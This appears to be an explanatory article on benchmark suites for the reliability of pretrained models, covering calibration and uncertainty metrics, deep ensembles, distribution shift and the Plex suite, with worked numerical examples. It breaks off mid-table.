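# Benchmark suites for the reliability of pretrained models across uncertainty tasks

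## What does it mean for a pretrained model to be reliable, and why test it on many tasks?

In machine learning, reliability means that a model works consistently across the conditions in which it is used, including those its training data did not cover. A reliable model is accurate, and it assigns high probabilities to correct predictions and lower ones to incorrect predictions, which lets people decide which outputs to act on. A reliability suite is a fixed set of datasets and metrics that tests one model on several of these abilities. Much of the early work concerned image and text classifiers, and one of its established test cases comes from eye medicine.

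Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that can lead to blindness, and doctors look for it in scans of the retina. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, turned the diagnosis into a test of uncertainty. They trained a classifier on 35,126 scans from the United States, each graded by a medical expert from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). The classifier must predict whether the grade is 2 or higher, the point at which international guidelines call for a referral to an ophthalmologist. They then tested it on 2,929 scans from India, which came from different patients and equipment and contained more noise and visual artefacts.

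A clinic in India needs the classifier to stay accurate on these scans. It also needs the classifier to have low confidence when it is wrong, because a scan goes to a medical expert only if the uncertainty is above a set threshold. Otherwise, the automatic diagnosis stands. This is a form of selective prediction, in which a model abstains on its least certain cases. A classifier can lose some accuracy in the move between countries and remain useful if the scans it misjudges mostly go to the expert. It is dangerous for the classifier to give a diseased eye a high probability of being healthy, because no one will examine that scan again.

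### Probabilities, pretraining and averaging

For each input, a classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each class. The numbers add up to 1, and users read the largest as the model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Nothing in the arithmetic guarantees this. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of its time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. It also found that a simple fix called temperature scaling worked on most datasets. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number, fitted on held-out data, before converting them into probabilities. This keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy does not change.

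Developers now rarely train a demanding classifier from scratch. They first pretrain a network on a large general dataset, such as millions of web images, and keep the resulting weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. They then finetune it, which means replacing the final layer with a new one and continuing training on labelled data for the task at hand. (A large pretrained model meant for many later tasks is also called a foundation model.) This is attractive because a hospital may have only thousands of labelled scans, while the web has billions of pictures. But web pictures look little like retinas, so what the network learned from them may transfer poorly. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) includes eye scans in its reliability suite as an example of difficult transfer.

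A deep ensemble consists of several networks that train separately, and its prediction is the average of theirs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a simple way to estimate uncertainty. Each of M networks (they recommended five) starts from different random weights and goes through the full training set in a different random order. Training has many local optima, so the networks end up with different weights. For an input $x$ the ensemble outputs

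$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x).$$

When the training data determine the answer, the members tend to agree and the average stays confident. On unfamiliar inputs the members can differ more, which makes the average less confident. But five networks need about five times the computing resources of one, which Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) consider impractical for large foundation models in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*. Their method imitates an ensemble inside a single model and adds less than 1% to its parameters.

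Bayesian neural networks also average over many settings of the weights, but derive the averaging from probability theory. Ordinary training settles on one value for each weight. The Bayesian treatment begins with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible settings $\theta$ of the weights, and updates it on the training data $D$ by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

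The result, called the posterior, favours settings that fit both the data and the prior. The network's prediction is the average of the predictions from every setting, weighted by posterior probability. No one can compute that average exactly for a network of realistic size, because $p(D)$ requires an integral over as many dimensions as the network has weights. Some methods draw a finite sample of settings, and others fit a simpler distribution in place of the posterior. A popular shortcut, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of one network at prediction time and averages several runs. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which argues for sampling, regards deep ensembles as a strong baseline but a valid approximation of the posterior only in special cases.

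### What can change between training and use

The move from American to Indian scans is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022) observe in *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems* that real-world data rarely match the training distribution. Tran, Liu and colleagues illustrate the main types of shift with pictures of dogs.

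Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of dogs receives a drawing of one. This is covariate shift, because the input looks different but the relation between input and label has not changed, so "dog" is still correct. If the test images are all terriers, this is subpopulation shift. Terriers did appear in training, perhaps in small numbers, but a good average over all dogs may have hidden poor results on them. If the test image shows a coyote, which belongs to a new class, none of the classifier's labels is correct, so it should flag the image. Researchers call this task open-set recognition. Older papers call it out-of-distribution detection, a phrase that many authors now apply to every kind of shift.

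These situations call for different behaviour from the confidence score. On drawings, it should fall only as much as accuracy does, because a model that still recognises drawn dogs need not send them all to a human. On coyotes, it should fall regardless. Moving between real hospitals also mixes the types of shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in scanner, patient population and disease prevalence together for its own set of retina scans. Where the disease is more common, an ambiguous scan is more likely to show a diseased eye. The relation between input and label may then have changed too, which covariate shift in the strict sense does not allow.

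### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

A low confidence score can have two causes. Data uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome, such as a blurred scan or a borderline eye that experts could not agree to call grade 1 or grade 2. More training scans would not remove it. Knowledge uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, such as when the Indian equipment leaves an artefact that was not in any American scan.

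An ensemble can separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty. Band and colleagues use entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. A certain prediction has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two classes has 1 bit. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members' own predictions is the data uncertainty, and the rest is the knowledge uncertainty. If four networks all give a scan a 50% probability of disease, the total is 1 bit, all of it data uncertainty. If two networks give 99% and the other two give 1%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit. But each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits are knowledge uncertainty, which comes from the networks' disagreement. With a single network that outputs 50%, we can't tell these two cases apart.

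The split between data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty hardly matters for referral. Band and colleagues rank scans by total uncertainty, since either kind can produce a wrong diagnosis. The split matters more under shift. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) applies deep ensembles to forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, and reports that the estimate of data uncertainty picked up a covariate shift only when knowledge uncertainty had risen substantially. But the split is less firm than the arithmetic suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. For example, a doubt that no number of extra scans would remove might disappear once the model also received the patient's medical history.

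### From single comparisons to suites

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained networks on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and distorted the test images with 16 kinds of corruption, each at five intensities. They ran similar experiments on newsgroup posts and advertising clicks. Every method got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on clean data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling, for example, worked well on clean and lightly corrupted images but fell behind as corruption increased. Deep ensembles did best on most metrics, and five members gave most of the benefit of fifty. Because an ensemble has more weights than a single network, they checked whether size explained the advantage by doubling the number of filters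 in single networks. The wider networks did no better at medium and high levels of corruption.

One of their results shows the risk of relying on any one dataset. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, a Bayesian method called variational inference held up best under shift, but it was difficult to get working on ImageNet.

*Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) addressed unfair comparisons between methods. Each paper used its own code and experimental protocol, so a new method could look good because the older ones were badly tuned. Retrospective checks in other areas of machine learning had often found that simpler baselines outperformed newer methods. The Uncertainty Baselines library supplied 83 baselines, covering 19 methods and nine benchmarks, along with trained models and tuning advice. The benchmarks already included the American eye scans.

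Tran, Liu and colleagues argued that research on reliability had fragmented by 2022. Much of it measured accuracy and calibration on ImageNet and its corrupted versions, while a separate literature developed methods for open-set recognition that often did worse on other tasks. It was unclear how far progress on one task carried over to the rest. They followed the example of GLUE, a collection of language tasks that had encouraged researchers to look for general-purpose techniques. Their reliability suite has ten types of task, covering uncertainty, generalisation under shift, and adaptation to new data from few labels. A single model must do well on all of them without custom design for each. To meet this requirement, they built image and language models called Plex, short for "pretrained large model extensions".

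A single metric can also be misleading, which supports the same conclusion. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by predicting the overall class frequencies for every input. In the American eye-scan collection, 19.6% of the training scans show sight-threatening disease, so a classifier could report a 19.6% chance of disease for every patient. On the American test set, where the true share is 19.2%, it would be almost perfectly calibrated and about 81% accurate. But it would not help a clinic choose which scans to refer, a failure that a test of selective prediction would reveal.

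The argument for testing on many tasks is strongest for pretrained models, because one set of weights serves many users whose data its developers will never see. The argument is weaker for a user with a single task. Tran and Lakshminarayanan acknowledge that the best model for any one task is usually a specialised one, and a hospital that only screens retinas has little use for a model that also detects wild animals.

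### Do large pretrained models make ensembles unnecessary?

The 2019 comparison used image networks that were trained from scratch and small by later standards. Researchers have since disagreed about whether its finding in favor of ensembles still holds, or whether large pretrained models make ensembles and Bayesian methods unnecessary under distribution shift. The suites are directly relevant to this dispute.

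The case for the single large model began with *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), which measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Under distribution shift, calibration improved with model size and correlated with accuracy, which suggests that ordinary progress in accuracy would also improve calibration. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) challenged the usual explanation of why ensembles help. Members of an ensemble disagree more on shifted images, but the extra disagreement almost disappeared when the comparison was between ordinary and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. One larger network also matched an ensemble of four smaller ones, both on average and on individual images.

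That finding can be reconciled with the 2019 result. Ovadia and colleagues made a network wider by doubling its filters and saw no gain at medium and high corruption, whereas Abe and colleagues picked a larger network that already performed as well as the ensemble. They claim that a suitable single model can match an ensemble, but enlarging any given model may not achieve this.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation image models, which are typically underconfident on familiar data, keep their calibration or even improve it under severe shift. Part of that improvement may occur because accuracy falls toward confidence that was already too low, which narrows the gap even when the model's confidence has not responded properly to the shift.

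Some tests on pretrained models support the use of ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic data shifts, using images that ranged from satellite pictures to mammograms. Models finetuned from foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of the finetuned models were the best calibrated. They credit pretraining for the first gain, and ruled out model size as the explanation in a separate check. Minderer and colleagues had found that increasing the pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on calibration. These findings can both be true, since pretraining could improve calibration even if adding more pretraining data does not.

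Pretraining is not always enough, either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite imagery under simulated cloud. For one model under heavy cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400, and temperature scaling left it at 0.403. Ensembles closed only part of the gap. A final layer based on a Gaussian process, a probabilistic method, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy. This supports designing models to estimate uncertainty.

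Some of the disagreement arises because developers differ in what they can still change. Tran, Liu and colleagues found that moving up one model size took about four times the compute, roughly as much as a four-member ensemble, and that the larger single model tended to perform better. That favours a larger model for anyone who has not yet spent their budget. A hospital that already has the largest pretrained model it can obtain needs to know whether averaging several finetuned versions would help. Roschewitz and colleagues found that averaging helped, but their ensembles combined three classifiers drawn at random from a pool built on different pretrained models, so some of the gain may come from that variety.

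Computation is also a concern for Bayesian methods. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling now takes about as long as ordinary training once each run has a good starting point, but that prediction with the samples can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with one network. For foundation models, they propose keeping most of the pretrained weights fixed and sampling only a small set of added weights. They expect sampling to be most clearly useful when a language model chooses among fixed categories, and concede that the benefit for open-ended text is still unclear.

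## How is each kind of uncertainty scored, and can a model pass one test and fail another?

Much of the evidence on ensembles and large models concerns calibration. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) counted 82 major calibration metrics for classifiers and object detectors. Reliability suites use a few of them, alongside scores for abstaining and for detecting unfamiliar classes. The choice of score can decide which of two models looks better.

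For example, two models might answer the same ten yes-or-no questions and each get eight right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.8 every time. Model B gives 0.99 on its eight correct answers and 0.90 on its two wrong ones.

| Score | What it measures | Better | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct answers | Higher | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Lower | 0 | 0.188 |
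| Calibration AUROC | How reliably correct answers have more confidence than wrong ones | Higher | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Log loss | Penalty for giving the true label a low probability | Lower | 0.500 | 0.469 |
| Brier score | Squared error of the probabilities | Lower | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| Accuracy after rejecting two cases | Accuracy on the eight most certain cases | Higher | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Oracle collaborative accuracy | Accuracy when a perfect expert answers the two least certain cases | Higher | 0.84 | 1.00 |
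| Error-retention area | Average error as an expert replaces fewer and fewer answers | Lower | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| F1-retention area | How well confidence separates good answers from bad ones | Higher | 0.56 | 0.68 |

A's confidence matches its accuracy exactly but doesn't indicate which two answers are wrong. B's confidence in its two wrong answers is much too high, but it is still lower than in its other answers, so rechecking the two least certain answers would catch both mistakes. Where a score depends on the order of A's tied cases, the table gives the expected value.

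### Expected calibration error

ECE compares the confidence $C$ of a prediction with the frequency of correct answers at that confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lvert P(\text{correct}\mid C)-C\rvert\,\big].$$

A real test set seldom contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and estimate

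$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big\lvert\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big\rvert,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence. All of A's predictions share one bin, with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8, so its ECE is 0. B has a gap of 0.01 on eight cases and 0.90 on two, which gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188.

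That figure for B assumes that 0.99 and 0.90 fall into different bins. If they shared one, B's average confidence would be 0.972 and its ECE 0.172. With ten bins of equal width, the result depends on whether 0.90 belongs to the bin below it or the bin above it.

Binning can also hide errors completely, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.72 and are right 62% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.78 and are right 88% of the time. Each half is ten points off, but in opposite directions, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Narrower bins would separate the halves but leave fewer predictions in each, which makes the measured accuracies noisy. Because the formula takes absolute values, the noise does not cancel out. If A's true accuracy is 80%, it will get exactly eight of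 ten new questions right only about 30% of the time. The rest of the time, its measured ECE will be above zero even though the model is perfectly calibrated. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as biased and very sensitive to how researchers implement them.

With more than two classes, the usual ECE covers only the class that the model ranks first. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) criticised this and found that the calibration error of a 100-class image classifier varied from class to class. Lane distinguishes two stricter standards. Class-wise calibration requires the predicted probabilities for each class to match its frequency, and full calibration requires the whole set of probabilities to match the class frequencies jointly. The calibration of lower-ranked classes matters in medicine, where a doctor may act on a 10% chance of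 a dangerous disease even if a harmless condition is more likely.

A model can also have a low ECE without being useful, like the classifier that gave every patient a 19.6% chance of disease. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) lists such cases among the most frequently mentioned drawbacks of ECE.

### Calibration AUROC

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) proposed calibration AUROC in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* for situations in which the ranking of predictions by confidence matters more than the confidence values. They studied online comment moderation, where a model labels most comments and passes the least certain ones to human moderators. For this purpose, the model's mistakes need to have lower confidence than its correct answers.

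The score treats confidence as a test for mistakes. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of mistakes that a threshold catches against the share of correct answers that it flags by accident. The area equals a probability. Take one correct prediction and one wrong prediction at random, with confidences $C_r$ and $C_w$:

$$\text{calibration AUROC}=P(C_r>C_w)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(C_r=C_w).$$

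Eight correct and two wrong answers make 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A ties on all 16, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. B ranks the correct answer higher in every pair, so it scores 1.0.

B would also score 1.0 if its confidences were 0.51 and 0.50, since calibration AUROC does not depend on their size. This insensitivity is the metric's main weakness, but also why it complements ECE. Someone with labelled data could partly correct B's miscalibration by lowering every 0.90 to 0.50, which would reduce its ECE to 0.108 without changing the order of its confidences. This kind of adjustment cannot help A because its ten confidences are identical.

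Another weakness of calibration AUROC is that it is computed on different mistakes for each model. Suppose a third model has four correct answers at confidence 0.95, four at 0.85, and mistakes at 0.90 and 0.60. Its calibration AUROC is 0.75. If further training corrects the mistake at 0.60 and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 90%, but calibration AUROC falls to 0.44 because the remaining mistake has high confidence and the newly correct answer ranks below it. The score can therefore fall when a model improves, so it is risky to compare models of different accuracy on it alone.

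### Log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two other scores work on each prediction separately and need no bins. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. Researchers usually reverse its sign and average it over $N$ cases, which gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL), or log loss:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcome. For $K$ classes,

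$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2,$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lane notes that the original definition did not divide by $K$, so A's score of 0.160 would appear as 0.320 in a paper that follows it.

Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$. The expected Brier score is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, whose derivative is $2(p-q)$, so the minimum is at $p=q$. The average absolute error lacks this property. With $q=0.7$, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, but a forecast of 1.0 has only 0.30. Training or selecting a model on absolute error would therefore favor exaggerated probabilities.

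Proper scores combine calibration with how much the predictions distinguish between cases. Lane describes a decomposition into three terms:

$$\text{score}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Here "reliability" has a narrower meaning than in a reliability suite. It is the penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the outcomes in each confidence group differ from the overall average. Uncertainty depends only on how variable the outcomes are.

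The decomposition explains the near tie on the Brier score when it is applied to whether each answer is correct. The uncertainty term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160 for both models. A has no miscalibration and no resolution, so it scores 0.160. B separates correct from wrong answers perfectly, so its resolution subtracts 0.160, but its miscalibration adds 0.162. B therefore scores 0.162, which is 0.002 worse than A. The decomposition works well here because many cases share the same confidence. Lane points out that it is less useful for modern classifiers, which rarely produce the same probability twice.

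Log loss reverses the order. B's two mistakes each add 2.30 to its loss, against 1.61 for each of A's, but B's loss is 0.21 lower on each of its eight correct answers, which more than makes up the difference. But if B had given its mistakes a confidence of 0.92 instead of 0.90, A would have won on log loss too.

Log loss has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if a model gives even one true label a probability of zero. Lane partly defends this, since a model should not rule out something that can happen, but warns that one case can have a large effect on the whole score. If the label is a clerical error, log loss heavily penalizes the model for being right. The Brier score limits the penalty for each case, but it barely separates a mistake at 99% confidence from one at 99.9%. You can't tell from either score alone whether a poor result comes from low accuracy or bad calibration. Kivlichan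 and colleagues found that the Brier score did not correlate well with how well a model worked with moderators, because it measures the order of the predictions only indirectly.

### Rejecting cases and sending them to an expert

An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accuracy changes as a model abstains on more cases. The evaluator removes the least certain fraction $\tau$ of cases and computes accuracy on the rest, repeating this for every $\tau$ from 0 towards 1. A useful confidence score makes the curve rise. After two rejections, B's accuracy is 100%. A's confidence scores give no basis for choosing which cases to reject, so its expected accuracy stays at 80% after two random rejections. The area under the whole curve is 0.80 for A and 0.98 for B.

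The area under the curve can be a poor guide to its shape. When Tran and colleagues tested their models on the Indian eye scans, every curve rose to a certain point and then fell. Past that point, the models were rejecting correct diagnoses and keeping wrong ones. A clinic that planned to reject a fixed share of scans would need to look at the curve near that share, because the area averages over many shares that the clinic would never use.

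*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area also gives too much weight to mistakes made at high confidence. Accuracy is calculated over the remaining cases, so a mistake counts for more as fewer cases remain. In a set of ten, a mistake on the most certain case reduces accuracy by 1/10 when all ten remain, by 1/9 when nine remain, and by 1 when it is the only one left. The average reduction over the ten steps is 0.29, against 0.01 for a mistake on the least certain case. As a result, a model can improve its accuracy or its ranking of cases and still get a worse area. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and the ranking of the scores changed substantially on five of them when they replaced this area with one they consider sounder.

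Oracle collaborative accuracy, which Kivlichan and colleagues also introduced, keeps the difficult cases in the count. The model sends the least certain fraction $\alpha$ to an "oracle", an imaginary expert who always answers correctly, and the score is the accuracy of the model and expert together:

$$\text{OC-Acc}(\alpha)=\text{accuracy}+\alpha\times\text{review efficiency}(\alpha).$$

Review efficiency is the share of referred cases that the model would have got wrong. With two of ten cases referred, it is 100% for B, so the combined accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.00. A refers two cases at random, so its review efficiency is 20% on average and its combined accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

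This score reflects a situation familiar to users, in which human time has a fixed budget. But real experts make mistakes, probably most often on the uncertain cases. Tran and colleagues used budgets between 0.5% and 5%. At 0.5%, even perfect referral can add only half a percentage point to accuracy, so differences in OC-Acc at that budget would mostly reflect the model's own accuracy.

### When one label dominates

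A toxicity filter can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without ever catching a toxic comment. In the two datasets that Kivlichan and colleagues used, about 2.5% of comments on news sites and 9.6% of those on Wikipedia discussion pages were toxic. A filter that labels every news comment harmless with 97.5% confidence is right 97.5% of the time, so its ECE is 0. At 100% confidence, its ECE would still be only 0.025. Tran and colleagues left the toxicity datasets out of their ECE results for this reason.

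This happens because ECE weights each bin by its size, and the harmless comments fill most of the bins. Suppose a filter flags 10 of 1,000 comments as toxic with 90% confidence, but only one of the ten is toxic. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 80 points, but these comments make up 1% of the total, so they add only 0.008 to the ECE.

Changing the bins does not solve the problem. A common alternative puts equal numbers of predictions into each bin, but *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) observes that most bins still contain mainly the majority class. *TCE* (2023) found cases in severely imbalanced datasets where a large majority of predictions fell into a single bin, so ECE did little more than compare the average prediction with the average label. On one dataset of web pages, several models had low error with both kinds of bins, but the paper's proposed test-based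 measure indicated that none was well calibrated.

A model can score well on calibration and still do poorly at selective prediction. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained models to detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. The main model that used both sources had an ECE of about 2%, which suggests good calibration. Letting it reject uncertain cases was supposed to make it safer, but on average made it worse at separating patients with a condition from those without it. Its AUROC was 0.739 with no rejection and 0.705 averaged over all rejection rates.

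Giving more weight to rare conditions during training raised ECE to almost 5% but improved the AUROC with rejection to 0.764. Temperature scaling lowered ECE slightly and left the AUROC with rejection unchanged. Someone who chose between these models by ECE would have picked the one that was worse at abstaining. The AUROCs with rejection have margins of error of about 0.10 to 0.14 either way, so the size of each difference is uncertain.

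Lechuga López and colleagues recommend computing ECE separately for patients with and without each condition. This exposes problems that the overall figure hides, but grouping patients by their true label produces a large calibration error even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 10% chance of a condition and ten of them have it, which is perfect calibration. For those ten, the model answered "no" with 90% confidence and was always wrong. Some of the "severe" miscalibration the paper reports for rare conditions may come from this grouping. The fall in performance with rejection does not depend on how ECE is computed.

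Like ordinary accuracy, oracle collaborative accuracy is misleading here because the filter that calls every comment harmless starts at 97.5%. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore prefer a version that uses AUROC, which measures how well the model and expert together separate toxic from harmless comments across all thresholds. Under this measure, a filter that gives every comment the same score doesn't benefit from most comments being harmless.

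### Retention curves

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of weather forecasts, translations and predictions of how vehicles will move. Many of these tasks have no simple right or wrong answer, so the benchmark needed scores that work with errors of any size. An error-retention curve plots the average error over the whole dataset as the model's own predictions replace a growing share of the correct answers, starting with the predictions it is most certain of. The error is zero at the start, when every case has the correct answer. The error can be a squared difference in temperature or, for a classifier, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one.

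In the ten-case example, B's curve stays at zero for the first eight retained answers and then climbs to 0.2. The area under it is 0.02, the lowest possible at 80% accuracy. A's expected curve is a straight line from 0 to 0.2, with an area of 0.10, the same as for a random order.

For a classifier, the area depends on just two quantities, the accuracy $a$ and the calibration AUROC $r$:

$$\text{area}=a(1-a)(1-r)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

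A model can reduce the area by making fewer mistakes or by more consistently giving them lower confidence than its correct answers. A model that is 90% accurate with meaningless confidence has an area of 0.05, and so does one that is 80% accurate with a calibration AUROC of 0.81. The area alone therefore doesn't show whether a model needs better confidence estimates or more accurate answers.

Malinin and colleagues wanted the test data to include both familiar and shifted inputs because they regard robustness and uncertainty as two halves of the same problem. Researchers had usually tested robustness by measuring how much accuracy fell on shifted data, and uncertainty by checking whether a model could tell shifted inputs from familiar ones. But a model may handle some shifted inputs well, and should then be confident about them. It may also fail on familiar but rare inputs, and should then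 be uncertain. A test that expects doubt about every shifted input would penalise a model for being confident when it is right. Since no training set can cover every situation, Malinin and colleagues argue that a model should be as robust as it can and signal uncertainty when it is likely to fail, so that a self-driving car, for example, can hand control to a person.

This argument supports using the area to measure the whole system, but it does not make the area a good diagnosis of the uncertainty estimates. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can dominate the area when most errors are of similar size. In tasks that predict a number, random noise in the outcomes also dominates once only the most certain predictions remain. Malinin and colleagues plot curves for a random order and a perfect order alongside the real one to help show how much of a model's result comes from its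 uncertainty estimates. For classifiers, the area avoids the exaggerated weight on confident mistakes, because each retained mistake in a set of ten adds 1/10 to the error however many cases are retained. Traub and colleagues recommend essentially the same measure, which they call the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve.

Malinin and colleagues added the F1-retention curve to put more emphasis on ranking. They first define an acceptable prediction, such as a temperature within one degree of the truth. They then accept the most certain predictions and calculate precision $P$, the share of accepted predictions that are acceptable, and recall $R$, the share of all acceptable predictions that the model has accepted. F1 combines them:

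$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If we accept the eight most certain answers in the ten-case example, B has an F1 of 1.0 and A has an expected F1 of 0.8. If we accept all ten, both have an F1 of 0.89. The area under the full curve is 0.68 for B and 0.56 for A. Malinin and colleagues also report F1 when the model retains 95% of its predictions, because they did not want any system to reject more than 5%.

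Traub and colleagues identified a serious flaw in the F1 area. Above an accuracy of about 56%, it falls as accuracy improves. A model that answers all ten questions correctly has an area of only 0.61, below B's 0.68. When each model accepts eight answers, B has complete recall because it has accepted all its good answers, while the flawless model has left out two of its own. The area averages over many such levels and penalises the flawless model at each one. F1 at 95% retention avoids most of this penalty because few good answers are left out, so it is the safer figure for comparing accurate classifiers.

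### Detecting unfamiliar classes

All the scores so far compare a prediction with a correct label. In open-set recognition, no available label is correct, so a different comparison is necessary. The evaluator mixes inputs from known classes with inputs from new ones and gives each an uncertainty score. The standard choice is one minus the highest class probability:

$$U(x)=1-\max_k p(k\mid x).$$

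The open-set AUROC is the probability that a random new input has a higher $U$ than a random known input, counting ties as half. $U$ works with any classifier and needs no extra training, but other scores can do better, including some that measure how far an input is from the training data inside the network.

The AUROC depends heavily on which new classes the evaluator picks. The largest Plex model scored 0.997 when separating ordinary photographs of objects and animals from pictures of house numbers, but 0.831 when separating ImageNet photographs from photographs of places. An AUROC also does not provide the threshold a user would need or show how many false alarms to expect when new classes are rare.

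A more basic weakness is that this score mixes data uncertainty with knowledge uncertainty, so a blurred photograph of a known animal may score higher than one of a coyote that closely resembles one breed of dog. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that, for the same reason, entropy can be a misleading way to detect new classes.

This conflicts directly with selective prediction. Suppose model B also receives five inputs from a new class and gives each a confidence of 0.95. Their uncertainty is 0.05, higher than the 0.01 of B's correct answers but lower than the 0.10 of its two mistakes. The open-set AUROC is 0.8, because the two mistakes are on known classes and count as false alarms. If B gave those mistakes a confidence of 0.99 as well, its open-set AUROC would rise to 1.0, but its calibration AUROC would fall from 1.0 to 0.5. Its confidence would then be useless for choosing which familiar cases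 to send to an expert.

Real models also rank differently on the two tasks. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet with the same type of network. A single ordinary network was highly competitive on the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting pictures of textures and of plant and animal species from outside the training classes. The rejection test used total uncertainty, while the detection test used an estimate of knowledge uncertainty alone, so part of the ensembles' advantage may come from having several members whose disagreement can be measured.

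## What does the Plex suite test, and what did larger models and more pretraining data change?

Tran and colleagues published their reliability suite in 2022 together with Plex, a family of pretrained models built to do well on it. The suite applies many of the scores above to a single pretrained model, across ten types of task and 40 image and text datasets. The Plex models come in three sizes and differ in their pretraining data, so the results show which abilities improved with scale and which did not.

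### Ten types of task

The tasks cover three areas:

- **Uncertainty:** calibration, selective prediction, open-set recognition and label uncertainty, which is the ability to match the spread of opinion among human labellers.
- **Robust generalisation:** the quality of predictions on familiar data, under covariate shift and under subpopulation shift.
- **Adaptation:** learning from a few examples, the quality of the model's confidence after such learning, and active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next.

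To test a model, the researchers first pretrain a network on a large general dataset. They then adapt a separate copy to each of 14 datasets, using either the full training set or only a few labels. Finally, they test each copy on held-out data from the same source and on shifted data from 26 further datasets. For example, the copy finetuned on ImageNet must recognise the same objects in blurred photographs and in paintings, and flag photographs of places that fit none of its classes.

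Four of the image datasets have shifted counterparts:

| What the test data change | Finetuned on CIFAR-10 | Finetuned on CIFAR-100 | Finetuned on ImageNet | Finetuned on RETINA (eye scans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
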